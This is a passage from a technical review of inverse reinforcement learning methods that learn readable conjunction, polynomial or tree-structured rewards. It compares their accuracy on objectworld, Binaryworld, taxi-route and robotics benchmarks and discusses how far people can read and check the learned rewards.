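The turn score is the share of intersections where the method predicts the driver's choice, and the route score is the share of the distance on the correct roads. Route scores are much lower, probably because one wrong turn can put the next several blocks of the predicted route on a parallel street.

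BNP-FIRL scores best on both measures, but most of its improvement over the shortest path doesn't depend on conjunctions. It predicts 9.22 percentage points more of the turns than the shortest path does, and MAP-BIRL achieves 7.91 of those points with separate weights. For distance, MAP-BIRL achieves 13.96 of the 15.79 points.

Comparing MAP-BIRL with BNP-FIRL's most probable sample best isolates the effect of conjunctions, because both use the same model of the driver and each relies on a single reward. The difference is 1.25 points for turns and 1.55 for distance. If we treat the two sets of errors as independent, these differences are about 2 and 1.5 times their standard errors, which is modest evidence. Both methods predicted the same trips, so a trip-by-trip comparison might give a clearer answer, but the paper doesn't include one.

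The two linear methods differ by much more than this. MAP-BIRL predicted 4.70 points more of the turns than MaxEntIRL, although both assign weights to the same 18 indicators. On this data, how an algorithm fits its weights mattered more than whether it can build conjunctions. Even the counting heuristic predicted more turns than MaxEntIRL.

BNP-FIRL's two versions are almost equally accurate, so the formulas a person can read from the most probable sample give a reward that predicts the taxis about as well as the average over samples does.

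Even the best method gets less than half of the route distance right. The 18 indicators include nothing about traffic or the time of day, which surely affect a taxi driver's route.

The drivers' true reward is unknown, so the taxi test can only measure predictions. Quite different formulas might have predicted the same turns, so good predictions don't show that the learned reward is the drivers' own. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) had the same limitation in its test on another set of real drivers.

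### How far the simulated rewards suit conjunctions

The simulated tests have a known true reward, but in objectworld that reward is a short formula over the supplied indicators, which include one for each of the two distances in the formula. BNP-FIRL only has to find these two indicators among 128 and combine them correctly. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making* (2017) describes using an Indian buffet process over known reward features as closer to feature selection than to feature learning. This understates what building conjunctions achieves in general, but it describes objectworld quite well.

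The highway reward also has a short formula. If the penalty for speeding is the same whichever police vehicle is near, and however many there are, four features are enough. Three are the indicators for speeds 2, 3 and 4. The fourth is this conjunction:

NOT speed 1 AND NOT speed 2 AND NOT police car within 2 AND NOT police motorcycle within 2

The conjunction is true when the car is going fast and no police are nearby. Giving it a positive weight, and lowering the weights on speeds 3 and 4 by the same amount, produces the penalty for going fast near police.

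Rewards like these give conjunction methods an advantage over methods that can't represent such rewards or don't favour short formulas. The rewards don't favour BNP-FIRL over FIRL, because FIRL's trees can express both of them too. BNP-FIRL's lead is therefore good evidence that its search finds the relevant conjunctions more reliably than FIRL's, at least on rewards of this kind.

GPIRL matched BNP-FIRL on objectworld with optimal demonstrations and slightly beat it on the highway, even though GPIRL has no built-in preference for short formulas. Where the true reward was a short formula, BNP-FIRL was still more accurate than GPIRL only when the demonstrations contained random actions.

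### Public code and independent tests

Choi and Kim ran the comparisons themselves. Their paper doesn't give the number of sweeps or the settings they used for α, β₁, β₂ and η, so anyone repeating the tests will probably need their program. Their research group, KAIST AIPR Lab, offers a MATLAB version on its page *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for IRL*.

Nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of the objectworld, highway or taxi experiments. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites the objectworld result instead of repeating it, and tests BNP-FIRL only on a different grid, where the reward depends on a count of coloured cells. BNP-FIRL did poorly there. The objectworld comparison in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers MaxEnt, GPIRL and a weighted version of each, but not BNP-FIRL. Researchers still use objectworld,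 though not always to test conjunctions. For example, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), the simulated experts have different favourite colours, and each one's reward is a weighted sum of colour indicators.

The closest work to a replication is *Neuroevolution-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Budhraja and Oates compared Choi and Kim's code with GPIRL. They used 16 by 16 grids with a separate random reward in every cell, and 30 indicators that encode a cell's row and column. An exact formula for such a reward needs about as many conjunctions as there are cells, so these grids are much less favourable to BNP-FIRL than objectworld. In the main tests, each run used one to eight four-step demonstrations, and the score was the share of actions the learned policy got wrong.

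The experiments used two kinds of decision process, each with and without random movement. On linearly solvable processes, which are closely related to GPIRL's model of the expert, BNP-FIRL made fewer errors than GPIRL with and without random movement. On standard processes, GPIRL did better when every action had its intended effect, and the two methods did about equally well when 30% of actions were random. GPIRL was the fastest method in all four settings. Budhraja and Oates overstate both sets of results when they call BNP-FIRL "consistently better than GPIRL" and say that this agrees with the 2013 paper.

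The averaged reward and the most probable sample were almost equally accurate on the taxi data, but Budhraja and Oates report that the average was significantly better at matching the expert's actions in their experiments. They left the most probable sample out of their comparison. On a grid with a reward of 100 in each corner, the average got 31% of actions wrong, while a neural network that combined the sampled rewards nonlinearly got 27% wrong.

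In a smaller test on 4 by 4 grids, BNP-FIRL's error rate rose from 23% with one rewarding cell to 50% with four. Each run had only four recorded actions, so the rise may reflect a shortage of data as much as any difficulty with conjunctions.

Budhraja and Oates did not run FIRL because, they said, GPIRL had already beaten it consistently. The evidence for BNP-FIRL's lead over FIRL, the clearest result in the 2013 simulations, therefore still comes from Choi and Kim's own tests.

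## 2015 to 2024: Rewards and environments that conjunctions handle badly

In the 2013 simulations, the true reward was always a short formula over the supplied indicators. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner tried a reward with no such formula. They proposed calculating rewards with a neural network that takes a state's features as input and outputs the state's reward.

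Training uses the maximum entropy model of the expert, as GPIRL does. In each round, the algorithm finds the policy implied by the current reward and works out how often that policy would visit each state. Where the expert goes more often than the policy, the reward should rise, and where the expert goes less often, it should fall. The chain rule turns these differences into changes to the network's weights θ:

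∂L/∂θ = Σₛ [expert's visits to s − policy's visits to s] × ∂r(s)/∂θ

L is the log-likelihood of the demonstrations. With no hidden layers, the network is a weighted sum, and the procedure reduces to the linear MaxEnt method.

Wulfmeier and colleagues first tested a network with two hidden layers on a 32 by 32 objectworld with two colours, using demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. Linear MaxEnt could not represent the reward well. GPIRL learned a good reward from few demonstrations, and the network matched it with more demonstrations. With distractor colours added, the network overfitted slightly more than GPIRL. These results give no reason to expect a network to learn more accurate rewards than GPIRL, although the network's computation grows more slowly as the reward becomes more complicated.

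### Counting blue cells

For their second test, the researchers designed Binaryworld, a grid where every cell is randomly red or blue. Each cell has nine yes/no indicators, one for the colour of each cell in the 3 by 3 block centred on it. The reward is positive if exactly four of those nine cells are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) gives the values as +1, −1 and 0.

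Binaryworld has no distractors. All nine indicators affect the reward, but each one alone barely predicts it. The best weighted sum of the nine explains only 5.5% of the variance in the reward across the 512 possible patterns. The network had the lowest expected value difference on both training and transfer maps. GPIRL needed many more demonstrations to do well, and BNP-FIRL did poorly.

This reward is hard to express with conjunctions. A regression tree that reproduces it exactly needs at least 252 leaves. A pattern with four blue cells earns +1. Turning one of its red cells blue makes five, which earns −1, and turning one of its blue cells red makes three, which earns 0. If the path to the pattern's leaf left any cell untested, the leaf would also contain a pattern with a different reward. The path must therefore test all nine cells, so each of the 9!/(4! × 5!) = 126 patterns with four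 blue cells needs its own leaf. The same argument applies to the 126 patterns with five blue cells, because changing any one cell gives either four or six.

The zero-reward patterns add another 168 leaves, so the smallest exact tree has 420. A path can stop early only after finding six blue cells or six red ones, because the number of blue cells can then no longer be four or five. A greedy algorithm would also have little guidance in building this tree, since all nine possible first tests tie and each reduces the squared error by only 0.6%.

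Wulfmeier and colleagues explain BNP-FIRL's poor result by saying that it would need 2⁹ = 512 conjunctions. This is too many. Patterns with zero reward need no conjunction, so 252 are enough, and overlapping conjunctions can reduce the number a little further:

- Give a weight of 46 to each single blue cell, −21 to each pair of blue cells, and 6 to each set of three. Apart from a constant, these 129 conjunctions add up to the correct reward for any pattern with three to six blue cells.
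- Use 92 conjunctions of all nine indicators to correct the remaining patterns, which have at most two blue cells or at least seven.

This makes 221 conjunctions. A better-chosen set may be smaller, but the expected number under BNP-FIRL's prior is only 2.8 for nine component features when α = 1, so the general explanation is probably right. The demonstrations would have to provide overwhelming evidence for each of very many conjunctions.

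A network can represent the same reward with four hidden units. Each unit adds up the nine indicators to get the number of blue cells, b, subtracts a threshold, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Writing this operation as [ ]₊, the reward is

r = [b − 3]₊ − 3[b − 4]₊ + 3[b − 5]₊ − [b − 6]₊

The network does better because it can add its inputs before applying a threshold. If a person supplied "at least 4 blue", "at least 5 blue" and "at least 6 blue" as component features, even linear MaxEnt could represent the reward exactly, with weights of +1, −2 and +1. Conjunction methods need many terms to build such counts from the individual cells. The same problem arises on a smaller scale with less contrived rewards. If a driver slows down when at least three of the six spaces around the car are occupied, an exact tree needs 35 leaves, while a single feature indicating that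 count would be enough.

Jin and colleagues explain that GPIRL struggles for a different reason. It assumes that similar features mean similar rewards, but here two patterns that differ in one cell can have opposite rewards, and patterns that differ in every cell can have the same one, as with an all-red block and an all-blue block, which both earn 0. Jin and colleagues put a second Gaussian process in front of GPIRL's so that the model could first learn new features from the nine colours. With 128 demonstrations, this two-layer model recovered the reward more accurately than GPIRL. Both methods did satisfactorily on the training maps, but the two-layer model did much better on transfer maps. Models other than neural networks can therefore handle this reward.

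Researchers have continued to use Binaryworld. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), for example, extends both Binaryworld and objectworld to experts with six different rewards.

### What the network gives up

The network's reward has no human-readable formula. With nine indicators, a person could list the reward for all 512 patterns and perhaps notice the counting rule, but objectworld's 128 indicators have far too many combinations to list.

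The network also needs more data. Wulfmeier and colleagues expected this to matter little in robotics, because robots can collect data themselves. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues were less optimistic in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), because a person has to provide the demonstrations. If someone shows a robot arm how to carry a cup without passing over a laptop, a flexible reward model could instead learn to reward keeping the cup upright or following curved paths. Ruling out these explanations takes many varied demonstrations.

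The deep network's rewards can be poor in states that the demonstrations rarely visit. *CWAE-IRL* (2019) compared several methods on a 10 by 10 objectworld and found that the deep network overestimated the reward in some places and tended to give negative rewards to those rarely visited states. This is only weak evidence of a general tendency, because the comparison shows a single map and comes from a paper proposing a rival method.

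In return, a network can work without the distance indicators. In a further experiment, Wulfmeier and colleagues gave a five-layer network only a map of which object or colour was in each cell. Its first two layers combined information from neighbouring cells, so it could learn the relevant spatial features itself. It needed more demonstrations than the network with ready-made features, but its results approached that network's.

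The most recent objectworld comparison suggests that a much smaller model can sometimes do better than the deep network. The model in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) learns one number for each feature, and these numbers together define a point. A state's reward is −½d², where d is the distance in a curved space from the state's features to that point. On 32 by 32 maps with 50 objects, this reward led to a lower expected value difference than linear MaxEnt or the deep network, on both training and transfer maps. The comparison included no conjunction method.

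Rusu and colleagues also fitted each model to 18 recorded walks through a museum gallery with 13 exhibits. Their 15-parameter reward matched the paths of four other visitors more closely than the network's 1,601-parameter reward did. When the researchers varied the distances to two exhibits together, the network's reward looked like a sum of two separate effects. The network apparently did not learn any interactions from the 18 walks, although networks can represent them.

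The curved-space reward did show interactions, which the researchers call "conjunctive effects", but they come from the curved distance formula rather than from conjunctions selected by the method. The formula mixes all the features, so some interaction is almost unavoidable. The interactions for all 78 pairs of exhibits also depend on the same 15 numbers, so the model cannot change one pair's interaction independently, as it could by adding a conjunction for that pair. Better evidence that the interactions describe the visitors is that pairs with stronger interactions tended to be pairs that the same visitors approached closely, even after the researchers accounted for the distance between exhibits.

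### Continuous states and hand-made indicators

Bobu and colleagues object that FIRL is unsuitable for continuous states, relies on hand-engineered component features, and requires a reward that conjunctions can express. They do not favour deep networks either, and propose teaching the robot individual features instead.

One answer to the first objection is that conjunctions work well as features in continuous states. "Cup tilted by more than 20 degrees AND less than 30 cm from the laptop" is either true or false at any position of the arm. Nine thresholds on each of seven joint angles give only 63 indicators. FIRL has difficulty because the same thresholds divide the joint angles into the ten million states counted earlier, which makes its quadratic program very large.

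BNP-FIRL avoids that program. It needs action values, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm could in principle estimate for a continuous task. But the sampler considers many thousands of rewards, and each could require a new training run, which would be impractical for most robots.

Software can generate the thresholds used in conjunctions, but it can't choose the quantities they apply to, and some quantities are hard to write as code. Bobu and colleagues let a person teach such quantities by moving the robot. To teach "close to the laptop", the person starts with the arm directly above the laptop and gradually moves it away, while the robot records a series of states in which the feature should steadily decrease. A recording of 20 states gives 190 ordered pairs, and a network learns a feature that respects this order. The robot then learns from demonstrations how to combine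 such features into a reward.

This usually led to rewards that generalised better than those of a deep network trained on demonstrations alone, although the results were less clear when novices taught the features in a simulator. A person still has to provide input, but no longer has to write a formula. A conjunction method could put thresholds on features learned this way, which would extend it to quantities that are hard to define.

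As for the third objection, thresholds let conjunctions approximate a smooth reward as closely as needed, but the number of features can grow quickly. If a reward rises steadily with one quantity, nine thresholds divide it into ten steps and keep the error within 5% of its range. Interactions between quantities need many more features. Suppose the penalty is speed multiplied by closeness to a police car, with both scaled from 0 to 1. A single feature, the product of the two quantities, gives this penalty exactly, but a tree that divides each quantity into equal bands needs 20 bands for each, or 400 leaves, to keep the error below 0.05.

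### Choosing among polynomials

For continuous tasks, the first of Baimukashev and colleagues' two 2024 papers uses every state variable, its square, and the product of each pair as candidate features. The four variables of the pole-balancing task, CartPole, give 14 candidates. The researchers chose these features partly because a policy that matches the expert's average for every candidate also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

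To choose among the candidates without knowing the true reward, the method uses an assumption of the maximum entropy model. If the probability of a recorded trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, then the logarithm of that probability equals the total reward minus a constant. An estimate of how likely each trajectory is can therefore stand in for its reward. The selection has three steps:

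1. Estimate how densely the demonstrations cover each region of the state space, and use this to estimate the log-probability of every demonstrated trajectory.
2. Add up each candidate feature along every trajectory.
3. Score each candidate with an F-statistic, which is larger when its totals correlate more strongly with the log-probabilities, and keep the highest-scoring candidates.

Ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning then finds the weights. The selection takes little time because it examines each candidate once and doesn't train a policy. However, a trajectory may be common because of chance or the starting position, not because the expert prefers it.

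The second paper, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), applies the idea to simulated walking and running robots. The researchers add products of three variables. They also estimate the probability of each state given the previous one, whereas the first paper treats the states as independent. HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot, has 17 state variables, so there are 1,139 possible products of up to three, but only 150 demonstrations. Fitting all the candidates at once to so few examples would pick up chance patterns, so the researchers score each one separately. They also add some non-expert trajectories, which they label as improbable.

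The table below combines the two papers' results. Each score is the average true reward that a policy collected, and higher scores are better within each row.

| Task | State variables only | Hand-picked features | Selected polynomials | Policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −467.78 | −214.13 | −216.84 | −156.99 |
| CartPole | 8.4 | 92.86 | 454.9 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −500 | −500 | −134.64 | −73.5 |
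| Hopper | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Walker2d | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 | 1,970 |

The selected polynomials did better than the hand-picked features on every task except Pendulum, where they were almost equal. On Ant, the policy trained with the polynomials scored higher than the one trained on the true reward, but both scores varied by nearly 1,000, so the difference means little.

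It is less clear how much selection contributed. In the first paper, using all the candidates gave scores of −220.81 on Pendulum and −132.32 on Acrobot, about the same as using the selected ones. Selection made a large difference only on CartPole, where it raised the score from 114.71 to 454.9. Baimukashev and colleagues do not report results from using all the candidates on the four larger tasks, where selection should matter most.

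The learned rewards for those tasks have 10 to 20 weights, compared with 609 in the neural networks of two adversarial methods. These methods learn a reward by training a network to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The polynomial rewards scored higher on all four tasks, although their lead over the better network on HalfCheetah was small (5,514 against 5,264). The demonstrations came from trained policies in simulation. The researchers have not tested the method on real robots or human demonstrations, and say it cannot yet handle images.

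### How products differ from conjunctions

Multiplying 0/1 indicators gives their conjunction, because "fast" times "police near" equals 1 only when both are true. The products of up to three indicators are therefore the same as the conjunctions of up to three plain indicators, so the selection procedure could be used on those conjunctions too.

Conjunctions and polynomial features differ once the variables are continuous. Baimukashev and colleagues rescale each variable to have an average of zero, so the product of two variables is positive when both are above average, but also when both are below it. A conjunction can be defined to be true only when both are above average. Polynomials also cannot represent a sharp boundary. A cubic function of distance that isn't zero everywhere can equal zero at no more than three distances, so it cannot represent a police penalty that is zero at every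 distance beyond 2, but a conjunction with one distance threshold can.

Products have an advantage when two variables matter only in combination. In the earlier exclusive-or example, no first test reduced the tree's error. With the speed and police indicators rescaled to −1 and +1, the reward is −½ times their product. Scoring candidates one at a time would find this product immediately, because it is already one of the candidates.

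However, products of up to three variables would not solve Binaryworld. The best reward built from such products of the nine cell colours explains only about 15% of the variance, compared with 5.5% for the colours alone.

For continuous tasks, polynomial candidates are usually easier to list than logical ones. Nine thresholds for each of HalfCheetah's 17 variables would give 153 indicators, 46,512 conjunctions of two, and about 4.7 million of three, compared with 1,139 products. But the polynomial method still needs someone to choose state variables related to the task. The true rewards for the walking robots depend on distance travelled and motor torque, neither of which was among the variables, so the method had to use related ones such as velocity. On HalfCheetah, the learned rewards still had a correlation of 0.78 with the true ones over 150 trajectories.

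More recent work has not settled how to supply the starting features. Some researchers still write them by hand. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) uses 16 binary indicators in its objectworld experiments for the colours of the nearest and second-nearest objects. The default map happened to contain no blue objects, so an expert meant to seek blue and avoid red could only demonstrate avoiding red. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the reward as program code.

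*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) needs no list of candidate features and solves for the features and their weights together. In one experiment, the true reward combined two features, an animal's home and its water. The method recovered two features, which the researchers then aligned using the true features. Without that step, each recovered feature could mix home and water, because two different mixtures with suitable weights give exactly the same reward.

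## 2013 to 2026: How far people can read and check the learned rewards

GPIRL was about as accurate as BNP-FIRL in the 2013 simulations unless the demonstrations contained random actions, so much of the reason to prefer BNP-FIRL is its readable output. Choi and Kim call the learned formulas "readily interpretable". They don't report testing this with readers, but they printed one set of formulas from objectworld and one from the taxi data. We can work out what a careful reader would conclude from each set, and for objectworld we can compare that conclusion with the true reward.

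### Four formulas for objectworld

These are the printed formulas and their weights:

| Weight | Conjunction |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | closer than 3 to colour 1 AND closer than 2 to colour 2 |
| −11.53 | closer than 3 to colour 1 AND NOT closer than 2 to colour 2 |
| −7.29 | closer than 3 to colour 1 AND NOT closer than 2 to colour 2 AND closer than 9 to colour 3 |
| 0.51 | NOT closer than 9 to colour 3 |

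The top two rows are the conjunctions in the true reward, with the right colours, distances and signs. The large weights are not a problem in themselves, because scaling up a reward doesn't change the best policy.

The other two rows involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. More than one conjunction can be true in the same cell, so a reader has to add the weights to find out what colour 3 does:

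| Cell | True reward | Learned reward, closer than 9 to colour 3 | Learned reward, farther away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near colours 1 and 2 | +1 | 8.61 | 9.12 |
| Near colour 1 only | −2 | −18.82 | −11.02 |
| Elsewhere | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

The two learned columns should be the same, but the penalty is much larger near colour 3. Measured from the reward of an ordinary cell, the penalty is 2.2 times the bonus near colour 3 and 1.3 times the bonus farther away, while the true ratio is 2.

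This can change what an agent does. If γ is 0.9, moves never fail, and crossing one penalised cell gets the agent to a rewarding area two steps sooner, the two extra bonuses are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71 bonuses at the moment of crossing. Under the true reward, crossing loses 2 bonuses, so the agent should go around. Under the learned reward, it goes around near colour 3 but crosses elsewhere, where crossing seems to lose only 1.3 bonuses. The mistake loses 0.29 of true reward, so it could easily go unnoticed in a low expected value difference.

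The demonstrations may have contained little evidence about cells far from colour 3. A circle of radius 9 covers about a quarter of a 32 by 32 grid. With ten objects of that colour scattered at random, only about 6% of cells would be more than 9 away from all of them, or somewhat more allowing for the map's edges. But BNP-FIRL's prior is meant to favour rewards that use few component features, so it should have favoured leaving colour 3 out. Either the demonstrations on this map happened to support the extra formulas, or the sampler never reached the simpler set. Comparing the posterior probabilities of the two sets would show which, but Choi and Kim don't report this comparison.

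Someone who didn't know the true reward couldn't tell from the formulas that colour 3 is a distractor. They would probably report that the expert especially dislikes being near colour 1 when colour 3 is around.

### Nine formulas for taxi drivers

The taxi formulas are harder to check, because nobody knows the drivers' true reward. All the weights are penalties:

| Weight | Conjunction |
|---|---|
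| −2.40 | hard left turn |
| −1.98 | highway AND NOT secondary street AND NOT below 20 mph AND NOT soft right turn AND NOT straight |
| −1.38 | above 40 mph |
| −0.41 | NOT highway AND NOT one-way |
| −0.27 | highway |
| −0.24 | NOT straight |
| −0.21 | NOT below 20 mph AND NOT two lanes AND NOT one-way |
| −0.12 | 20–30 mph |
| −0.11 | primary street |

Choi and Kim describe these as "fairly intuitive". Some are, such as the large penalty for a hard left turn. The second formula is harder to read, partly because it tests whether a highway is also a secondary street, which is redundant because each road has only one type. Without that test, the formula penalises any turn other than a soft right when the road is a highway with a speed limit of at least 20 mph. Choi and Kim explain the exception as taking an exit ramp.

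The sampler can be expected to include redundant tests like this one. Adding one leaves the likelihood unchanged, so only the prior affects whether it is included. The conjunction has four other members, and there are 18 component features, so the odds of including the test are 4 to 14. As long as "secondary street" is switched on, the sampler will include the test 22% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the drivers.

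As in objectworld, readers have to add the weights of all the formulas that are true. A hard left turn on a one-way highway with a limit above 40 mph makes five formulas true, and their weights sum to −6.27. The "hard left turn" row accounts for only 38% of that total.

Reading the rows separately can reverse a comparison. Choi and Kim conclude that the drivers prefer primary streets to highways, citing weights of −0.11 for primary streets and −0.27 for highways. But the fourth formula adds −0.41 on every two-way road that isn't a highway. For going straight on a two-way road with two lanes and a speed limit of 30–40 mph, the total is −0.52 on a primary street and −0.27 on a highway, so the highway has the higher reward.

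Their conclusion holds for one-way roads that are otherwise alike, and also between a fast highway and an ordinary city street. The cost of going straight is 1.65 on a one-way highway with a limit above 40 mph, compared with 0.64 on a two-way, two-lane primary street with a limit of 20–30 mph. But most of that difference comes from the speed limit, not the type of road.

None of the nine formulas is true for a taxi going straight on a one-way secondary street with a speed limit of 30–40 mph, so driving there has no penalty. Choi and Kim intended every step before the destination to have a negative reward, but requiring negative weights doesn't guarantee this if no formula applies. An agent using only the printed formulas would have no reason to prefer a short route along such streets to a long one.

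### Adding weights or following a path

A reader of FIRL's output doesn't have to add anything, because following one path through the tree leads to the whole reward. Having only one constructed feature per state may make FIRL less accurate, but it makes a particular state's reward easier to look up. If the four objectworld formulas were rewritten as a tree, it would have six leaves, one for each total in the table above.

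Trees are worse for other questions, such as whether colour 3 matters. In the objectworld example, FIRL built 21 features where BNP-FIRL built four, and in a tree with 21 leaves the average path has at least 4.5 tests. A reader would have to compare leaves from different parts of the tree to find out whether colour 3 matters. With BNP-FIRL, the reader only has to look for colour 3 in the list of formulas.

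A reader also has to add up the terms in the polynomial rewards of Baimukashev and colleagues, and those terms can take any value, not just 0 or 1. Software can do the addition for any of these methods. A table of totals for the 576 combinations of road and turn in the taxi data would be too long to read, but a person could look up a few rows at a time and would be less likely to misjudge the highways.

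### Formulas that agree on one map

Even a short formula with no redundant tests can fit every demonstration and still be wrong about the expert. Suppose the driver who speeds except near police is trained on a road where police cars park under every bridge and nowhere else. "Fast AND police near" is then true in the same states as "fast AND under a bridge". If "fast" has a weight of +1, the reward is the same everywhere on the map whichever formula gets a weight of −3. More demonstrations on this road cannot show which formula is right, and both have an expected value difference of 0.

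On a new road, police may patrol in the open and some bridges may have no police. An agent with the bridge formula speeds past the patrols, losing 2 per step compared with slowing down, and slows down under empty bridges, losing 1.

BNP-FIRL's averaged reward handles this better. If half the samples use each formula, driving fast gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 both near police and under bridges. The agent slows down in both places and loses reward only under the empty bridges. But the published formulas come from a single sample, so a reader wouldn't see that another explanation fits equally well. Printing formulas from several samples would reveal the alternative. A program could also reveal it by comparing the component features in advance and listing those that always agree in the demonstrated states.

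A person might also notice the problem by reading the formula, because it seems odd for a driver to slow down under bridges. Readable rewards are useful because they let people apply common sense, which can supply information that the demonstrations lack. The later work on trees includes several real cases where researchers found errors this way.

### Reward trees learned from comparisons

*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) learns rewards from comparisons instead of demonstrations. A person sees two recordings of an agent and says which is better and by how much. The algorithm uses these answers to estimate a score for each recording, then divides the score equally among the recording's time steps. It grows a regression tree that groups steps with similar scores, and prunes the tree using a penalty for each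 leaf. Each test in the tree compares one measurement with a threshold, so each leaf is a conjunction with a single reward, as in FIRL.

The researchers used four simulated tasks and 600 to 620 comparisons for each, which they estimate would take a person about an hour. When a program made the comparisons using the true reward, the resulting agents matched an agent trained on that reward on two tasks and did slightly worse on the other two.

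They also collected comparisons from 62 people. The learned rewards worked almost as well as before for landing a spacecraft and balancing a pendulum, but failed for driving a car to a goal and for crossing a maze to reach food. The participants had ranked the two failed tasks as harder to judge than the other two.

The car's tree has eight leaves and makes the failure easy to diagnose. It gives +0.613 per step for being very close to the goal, which is sensible. But it also gives +0.254 for meeting all of these conditions:

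- The car is at least 5.84 from the goal.
- It is in a narrow corridor around its starting line.
- The goal is more than about 125 degrees to its left or right on one side, so the car is facing away from it.

In one episode the car met these conditions for all 200 steps and collected about 51 in learned reward. In another it reached the goal and collected about 63, so the wrong behaviour was rewarded nearly as much as reaching the goal. Bewley and Lecue trace the reward for staying in the corridor to the recordings. The car always starts facing right, so most of the successful recordings showed it driving straight ahead to a goal on that side. Staying in the corridor therefore coincided with success, much as bridges coincided with police.

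Learning can also produce a very accurate tree. In one run of the maze task, where the program made the comparisons, the leaf with the highest reward covered positions with x at least 7.95 and y at least 8.06. The food was where x and y were both at least 8.

These readings all come from Bewley and Lecue, who knew what each task was supposed to reward. The 62 participants only compared recordings, so we don't know whether they could have found the fault in the car's tree. They would have been good people to ask, because the tree was meant to express their preferences.

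### A missing condition in CartPole

In an ordinary tree, a state goes either left or right at each test, so a small change to a test usually has no effect, and training methods that rely on gradients can't improve it. Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, used trees where each state goes left with a probability between 0 and 1:

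p(left) = σ(β(w · x + b))

Here x is the state, w and b are learned, β controls how sharp the decision is, and σ converts any number to a probability. The reward is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. After training, one can instead use only the most probable leaf, which makes the reward easier to read because each reward again comes from one path.

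Their first test was the pole-balancing task, CartPole. The true reward is itself a conjunction. It is 1 when the pole is within 12 degrees of upright AND the cart is within 2.4 units of the centre, and 0 otherwise. A program used this reward to choose the better recording in each of 2,000 pairs, and the researchers trained a tree with three tests and four leaves on its choices. These are the average true rewards of the resulting policies, out of a possible 200:

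| Reward used for training the policy | Cart starts near the centre | Cart starts near the edge |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 200.0 | 172.0 |
| Tree, most probable leaf | 200.0 | 7.7 |
| Tree, average over leaves | 190.9 | 8.8 |
| Neural network | 156.3 | 20.7 |

The recordings came from an agent that moved at random, so the pole usually fell long before the cart could leave the track. "Pole upright" and "pole upright AND cart on the track" therefore agreed almost everywhere. The tree's tests depend mostly on the pole's angle, and none captures the limits of the track. Kalra and Brown call this "silent misalignment", because the policy gets a perfect score until the starting position changes.

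Kalra and Brown could see the missing condition in the tree before training any policy. With the neural network, they had to train a policy and start it near the edge of the track to find the same fault. However, a missing condition is harder to notice than a strange one, because the reader has to know that it should be there. Kalra and Brown knew because they had set the true reward, but someone who hadn't thought about the edge could have read the tree and found nothing wrong.

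Trees for larger problems were less readable. In a grid where each cell shows a handwritten digit from 0 to 3, a tree with four leaves led to 95% of the best possible return using the most probable leaf and 98% using the average across leaves. Each test in the tree weights every pixel of an image, so the researchers had to use heatmaps to interpret the tests. For digits from 0 to 9, a tree of depth 4 still led to 93% and 97%, but the researchers found it hard to tell how it sorted the digits.

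On two Atari games, the trees did worse than a neural network. Kalra and Brown report the average of the middle half of the scores, which limits the effect of extreme runs. In Breakout, the best tree scored 29.3 and the network 48.9. In Beam Rider, the best tree scored 94.9 and the network 254.9. Both of these trees used the average over leaves. Trees that used the most probable leaf are easier to read, but they scored at most 16.6 in Breakout and 64.1 in Beam Rider.

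Examining the Beam Rider tree still showed that it wrongly gave no reward to states where the agent had just destroyed an enemy ship. A yellow flash marks such a hit, but a similar flash appears when the agent loses a life, and the tree apparently failed to distinguish them. The trained agents moved to one side of the screen and never fired. Agents trained with the neural network's reward did the same, but nothing in the network had revealed the problem beforehand.

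Kalra and Brown used existing or program-generated comparisons and, like Bewley and Lecue, themselves interpreted the trees. They mention earlier work by Sanneman and Shah (2022) on human-centred ways to evaluate reward explanations, so a study with readers should be feasible. Most research on explaining reinforcement learning has concentrated on behaviour rather than rewards. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action, with no separate category for the reward function.

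### Rewards as program code

Program code can express much more than a conjunction can, such as counting, measuring distances or comparing a number on a screen with an instruction. The January 2026 version of *GRACE* describes how a language model can search for a reward written in Python, starting from expert recordings and recordings of random behaviour:

1. The model reads some of the recordings and writes a first set of reward functions.
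2. An evolutionary search improves them. The model receives an existing function, examples of states that it scored wrongly and the scores it gave, and writes a corrected version. The search keeps the functions that best give high values to expert states and low values to the others.
3. An agent trains on the best function. Its recordings join the negative examples, where they may expose loopholes, and the search continues.

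The last step was only necessary for the simulated walking robots. On BabyAI, a set of small grid tasks with written instructions, the researchers ran the search once, with eight expert recordings per task. For comparison, they gave GAIL, an adversarial method with a neural network, 2,000 recordings per task. They also trained agents on the true reward. Some of the success rates were:

| Task | GRACE | GAIL | True reward |
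|---|---|---|---|
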